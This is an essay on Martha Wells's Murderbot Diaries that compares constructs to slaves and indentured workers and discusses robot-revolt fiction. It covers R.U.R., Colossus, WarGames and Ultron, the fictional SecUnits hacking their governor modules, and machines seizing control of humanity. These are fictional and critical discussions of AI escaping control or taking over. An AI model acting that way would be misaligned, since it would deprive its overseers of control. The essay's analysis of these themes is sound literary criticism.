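Murderbot can depend on friends and still refuse an owner, as long as it can turn down their help and leave. It relies on Mensah's team for identity papers, drones and a place to live. Mensah relies on it too. In *Home*, it notices that she is avoiding treatment for the trauma of her kidnapping and tells her to get it. Neither can order the other to accept help. The arrangement is still fragile, because it depends partly on Mensah's position as a planetary leader and on the goodwill of a few people who know Murderbot well. A construct that arrived on Preservation without such friends would have only the law to protect it, and that law has gaps and requires constructs to have a guardian.

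Murderbot is unlikely to be the one who changes that law. Wells told Byrd that it has little interest in activism or in fixing big problems, and mostly concentrates on keeping the people it cares about safe. In the 2026 conversation with Wendell, she told readers who wonder why it hasn't started a SecUnit revolution that it is obviously not that person. Its anxiety makes it unsuited to the task, and it is "looking for a really easy job". This is consistent with a story about choosing one's own future, because a freed person who had to liberate others would have been given another duty.

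Three may choose differently. In *Platform Decay*, it goes off on its own around the torus, a station that encircles a planet, and frees other SecUnits. Wells said that she first imagined Three as something like a sidekick for Murderbot, but then felt this was too close to things she had already done. She agreed when Wendell suggested that Three was destined to be a union organiser. One of the freed units later contacts Murderbot, and Wells thinks it was probably trying to offer Murderbot the code.

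## The parallels Wells draws with slavery, robot stories and company labour

Three's decision to free other SecUnits brings the series close to a robot revolt, the oldest plot in robot fiction. The word "robot" reached English through *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Wells discussed the play in her 2024 Williamson Lecture, in a passage that Liptak reprints, and said that arguments for and against enslaving sentient beings are "baked into the origin" of robot stories. *R.U.R.* is about a slave revolt by artificial beings that a corporation created to serve humans, and Čapek opposed their enslavement. Wells therefore finds it interesting how many later stories assert that it is somehow okay to create a sentient being whose only purpose is to serve. Many end with the machine objecting and going on a murderous rampage, which brave humans have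 to defeat.

Most of this passage also appears in the New Scientist essay, where Wells adds that the rampage "becomes justification for the enslavement" and for destroying the machine. But the humans enslaved the machine before it had hurt anyone, and it turned violent because of what they did. Even so, an audience that has just watched the rampage may well conclude that the humans should have controlled the machine more tightly.

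Čapek's own robots kill every human on Earth except one, so a writer can include a robot rampage and still oppose the robots' enslavement. Čapek puts much of the blame on the factory's managers, who keep producing robots because they sell, even after governments start using them as soldiers. His robots are made of artificial flesh, which makes them closer to Murderbot than to most later robots. Their name comes from *robota*, the Czech word for the unpaid labour that serfs owed their lords.

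Wells doesn't name any of the later stories in the essay. Everything Is Horrible's *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* gives *Avengers: Age of Ultron* as an example. In the film, Tony Stark tries to turn a sentient AI into a global defence program, and it sets out to take over the world. The filmmakers don't intend viewers to see Ultron as an enslaved person fighting for freedom. The good robots in such stories are the obedient ones, like Arnold Schwarzenegger's in *Terminator 2*.

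Wells says only that "many" stories assume enslaving artificial persons is not wrong, which leaves room for well-known exceptions. Eason's *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* describes the artificial people in Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* as more human than the real humans, and as rebels against the corporate system that enslaved them. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) takes nearly the opposite view of the genre from Wells's. It says science fiction seems to accept that enslaving artificial persons is wrong, and cites Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", about the rather tragic life of a robot that has to obey humans.

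The IEET essay is about the philosopher Steve Petersen, who defends the position that Wells attacks. He argues that humans could design persons to do jobs such as ironing without wronging them. The idea is appealing because a robot that loves ironing doesn't seem to lose anything by doing it. Even if he is right, the company that owns Murderbot can't use his argument, because it needs a governor module to make its SecUnits obey and so evidently hasn't created persons who want to do what it tells them.

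Wells doesn't object to creating a mind to do a particular job. She told Scientific American that ART was "very intentionally created to work with humans" as part of a team, and so has never had to deal with much of what Murderbot has. She also enjoyed a description of ART as what Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, would be if it were an academic with a family. In the lecture, she objected to creating a sentient being whose *only* reason to exist is to serve, and ART has much more in its life than that.

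### When a dangerous machine is a slave in revolt

The lecture also quoted Ann Leckie's comparison of evil-AI plots to slave revolts, which Wells had been citing since 2018. PZ Myers, a biologist and blogger, reproduces the quotation in Freethought Blogs' *You’ve all read the Murderbot series, I presume?*. Leckie says the "AI takes over" story turns slaves who are defending their lives, or who want to be treated as sentient beings, into super-powerful villains bent on destroying humanity. She thinks this affects how people react to real oppressed populations, because it reinforces the idea that those who seek justice are "actually an existential threat".

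A machine can be a slave in revolt only if it has a mind, and some stories about dangerous machines don't require the machine to have one. According to Locus, Wells named two films as influences in the lecture, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *WarGames*. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager connects to a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer doesn't distinguish the game from the real thing and tries to launch real missiles. It is carrying out its task, and the plot works whether or not it is sentient, so the people trying to stop it aren't putting down a slave revolt.

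*Colossus* (1970) is a harder case. In Strange Horizons' summary, Dr. Charles Forbin designs a supercomputer to manage the American nuclear arsenal. It develops unexpectedly fast, contacts a similar Soviet system and brings it up to its own level. The two then use the weapons to force humanity to obey them. If Colossus is sentient, its makers created a mind solely to guard missiles, which is what Wells objects to. But it goes on to rule humanity, and a viewer can fear that without wanting to excuse slavery.

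Leckie could reply that slaveholders also accused rebels of wanting to rule, and that the filmmakers chose to give Colossus this motive. That is fair, and writers who keep giving machines that motive can be criticised for it, but not every such story is a disguised slave revolt. A commenter on Myers's post, chrislawson, agrees that many robot uprisings are barely disguised slave revolts with the owners as victims, but thinks a likelier disaster is an AI that turns a huge amount of resources into some stupid widget because nobody tested its instructions properly. That machine has no grievance, and the people who fear it are worried about bad engineering. Leckie's reading works for the many stories, such as *R.U.R.*, in which a sentient machine is forced to serve and fights to stop.

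Her claim about real people needs different evidence. Myers finds it familiar from politics, where he says it is a winning game to pretend that oppressed people are waiting to rise up and kill everyone. His comparison suggests that the fear exists, but not that robot stories have strengthened it. Slaveholders in the Americas feared revolts long before anyone wrote about robots. Leckie says only that the stories reinforce the idea, which is plausible, but neither she nor Wells offers a way to tell how much.

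Wells illustrates the claim in a scene from *Artificial Condition*, which Menendez recounts in *Rebel Cyborgs*. ART asks Murderbot why it doesn't like shows with SecUnits in them. Murderbot answers that there aren't many, and that the SecUnits are always villains or the villain's minions, "heartless killing machines that could go rogue at any second, for no reason". Murderbot goes back to Ganaka Pit partly to find out whether it had hacked its governor module in order to kill its clients. Menendez argues that the shows have made it doubt what it remembers. They also make a convenient cover story for the sabotage behind the massacre, because everyone was ready to believe that SecUnits kill without reason. Leckie is concerned with what audiences learn to think of the oppressed, and Murderbot, as a viewer of these shows, has learned to think the same of itself.

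### The human workers

Humans in the Corporation Rim are often unfree as well. Wells writes in the essay that Murderbot's contracts at mining colonies involved supervising indentured workers, whom employers see as "only slightly less discardable than the constructs and bots". The company thus rents out enslaved guards to control workers who cannot leave, and angry workers can reach a guard much more easily than the corporation.

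The bluntest statement about these workers is in *Home*, where Mensah reads a document that the character Bharadwaj has drafted for her documentary. It begins, "The Corporation Rim has always been a slave state". Bharadwaj adds that the Rim calls its slavery "contract labor", and that producing constructs is just a more horrific twist. She is trying to persuade people on Preservation, so the phrase should not be taken as Wells's own verdict, though it is hard to find anything in the essay that contradicts it. SF Encyclopedia's *Wells, Martha* likewise says that the people of this world accept debt-slavery.

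The novel *System Collapse* (2023) shows how free people can end up under such contracts. The Barish-Estranza corporation has sent rescue ships and additional SecUnits to a planet in danger, according to the summary printed with *Read the Third Chapter of System Collapse by Martha Wells* (2023). The colonists need the help, but accepting it could put them in the corporation's labour camps. Murderbot spends much of the book trying to prevent this.

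Preservation began with a similar calculation. Its people descend from colonists whom a corporation left to die because, Wells writes in *Home*, rescuing them was "deemed not cost-effective". A passing ship saved them only because it was there and could. When Ephraim questions Mensah about Murderbot, she thinks of this history and expects that he won't dispute Murderbot's standing as a refugee, because everyone on Preservation comes from refugees.

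Historians usually separate indenture from slavery. An indentured servant in colonial Virginia served a master for a fixed number of years and kept some legal rights, whereas an enslaved African was property for life, and so were an enslaved woman's children. A second commenter on Freethought Blogs describes the Rim's system as multi-generational bonded labour. If children inherit their parents' contracts, indenture differs little from slavery. A construct is still worse off than a contract labourer, because a company owns its body outright and can kill it.

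In *Home*, Mensah makes a more personal comparison, between her own captivity with GrayCris and the enslavement of a construct. She decides that both involve "being treated as a thing". Then she tells herself she is being foolish, since she was a hostage for a few days and Murderbot went through far more. But she would tell anyone else in her position that such comparisons are unhelpful, because "fear is fear". It is sensible to read the parallel between constructs and indentured workers the same way, since both can suffer the same kind of wrong without suffering it equally.

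Wells extends the parallel to ordinary jobs. When Green suggested on Life's Library that society dehumanises soldiers, Wells added farm workers, fast-food workers and "anybody in the service industry". She said people need these services but don't want to give those who provide them an internal life. Her comparison is about how people see workers. A fast-food job still differs from slavery because the employer doesn't own the worker, who can resign. The comparison closely fits the first part of *All Systems Red*, where Mensah's well-meaning team treats its SecUnit as equipment. Mensah admits in *Home* that they had come to think of it as "a faceless machine, a convenience".

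### Which slavery

Wells comes closest to drawing a parallel with a particular history in an interview with Kenna Hughes-Castleberry of Space.com, *Martha Wells' next 'Murderbot Diaries' book is 'the family roadtrip from hell'* (2026). When Hughes-Castleberry asked what Wells wished interviewers would bring up more, Wells repeated her complaint about people who ignored the slavery, and called the series "basically a science fiction slave narrative".

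A slave narrative is an autobiography by someone who has been enslaved. The best-known ones are American, such as those of Frederick Douglass (1845) and Harriet Jacobs (1861). Abolitionists circulated them so that readers would hear about slavery from people who had lived through it. Like these narratives, The Murderbot Diaries have a first-person narrator, an escape and, to some extent, an education. Douglass secretly taught himself to read and learned from books and newspapers that people were arguing against slavery, and Murderbot secretly learns about the wider world from serials. In *Exit Strategy*, Mensah proposes something like a slave narrative when she tells Murderbot that "a full account of your situation, in your own words" could help the movement for construct citizenship. Menendez notes that Murderbot finds the idea attractive. Wells did not spell out any of these similarities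 to Hughes-Castleberry.

In the lecture passages, the essay and the interviews, Wells talks about slavery, slave revolts and enslavers in general, without naming a country, period or people. Leckie's phrase "real world oppressed populations" is just as broad. This breadth lets Wells write about indenture, debt and outright ownership in one invented economy without having to match any of them to a historical case. But it leaves out things that were important in particular places. Slavery in the United States depended on ideas about race, which slaveholders used to deny the humanity of people who were as human as they were. Constructs really are a different kind of being from humans, and a company manufactured them. A reader who maps the books directly onto American slavery has to set this difference aside.

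### Corporations, Mars and today's AI

In Wells's 2025 interview with Scientific American, Moskowitz remarked that the Corporation Rim seemed even more prescient than it had in 2017. Wells agreed, "disturbingly so". She said society had been heading in this direction for 10 or 15 years, and blamed the idea that a corporation is "somehow more of a person than an actual human individual".

In law, corporate personhood mostly means that a company can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. It doesn't rank companies above people, so Wells must be talking about how much their interests count in practice. Legal personhood can also be very different from the kind she writes about, since a company can be a legal person even though it has no mind and its shareholders can buy and sell it. Murderbot has a mind but no legal standing in the Rim, where a company owns it.

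Wells then said that private companies are promoting settlement on Mars as an answer to all problems, but she expects the settlers to be "some billionaires and their coterie and their indentured servants". It would be a paradise for the billionaires and the reverse for everyone else. She also said that companies working for profit could not produce the careful scientific progress that NASA has. This is a prediction about a settlement that doesn't exist yet, and she gives no details of the contracts. But a worker on Mars could hardly quit and go home without the employer's ship, and the Rim's contract labourers are in much the same position.

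Wells does not extend the parallel to present-day AI. She told Scientific American that ChatGPT is not a machine intelligence because a large language model matches patterns in words and has no "sentient individual intelligence at this time". In the essay she writes that such systems are no more sentient than a coffee cup and much less useful. The remark about usefulness is out of date, since AI systems in 2026 do skilled work in programming and mathematics, though this ability doesn't settle whether they are sentient.

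Other people have made stronger claims about the industry while discussing her work. Scientific American's introduction says Wells suggests in the books that the real threat is "tech companies enslaving robots to drive up profits." Myers wrote that the people behind AI want slaves who are totally under their control. He also says that current chatbots have no will of their own, so he can only be describing what their makers want. Wells's remark at the 2024 lectureship, as Locus reports it, was milder: "You can imagine corporations wanting to control people and machines."

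She worries more that people will see minds where there are none. She told Scientific American that fictional AIs have probably helped convince the public that machine intelligence is possible and already here. She added that corporations are exploiting people's habit of treating things that respond to them as human. Her example in the lecture was the program that animated the battles in *The Lord of the Rings*. Its makers had to adjust it because the simulated soldiers kept running away, and she said it was tempting to think the program had decided that people hurting each other was wrong. A commenter on Myers's post quotes a more mundane explanation, that soldiers at the edge of the crowd headed for open space and others followed.
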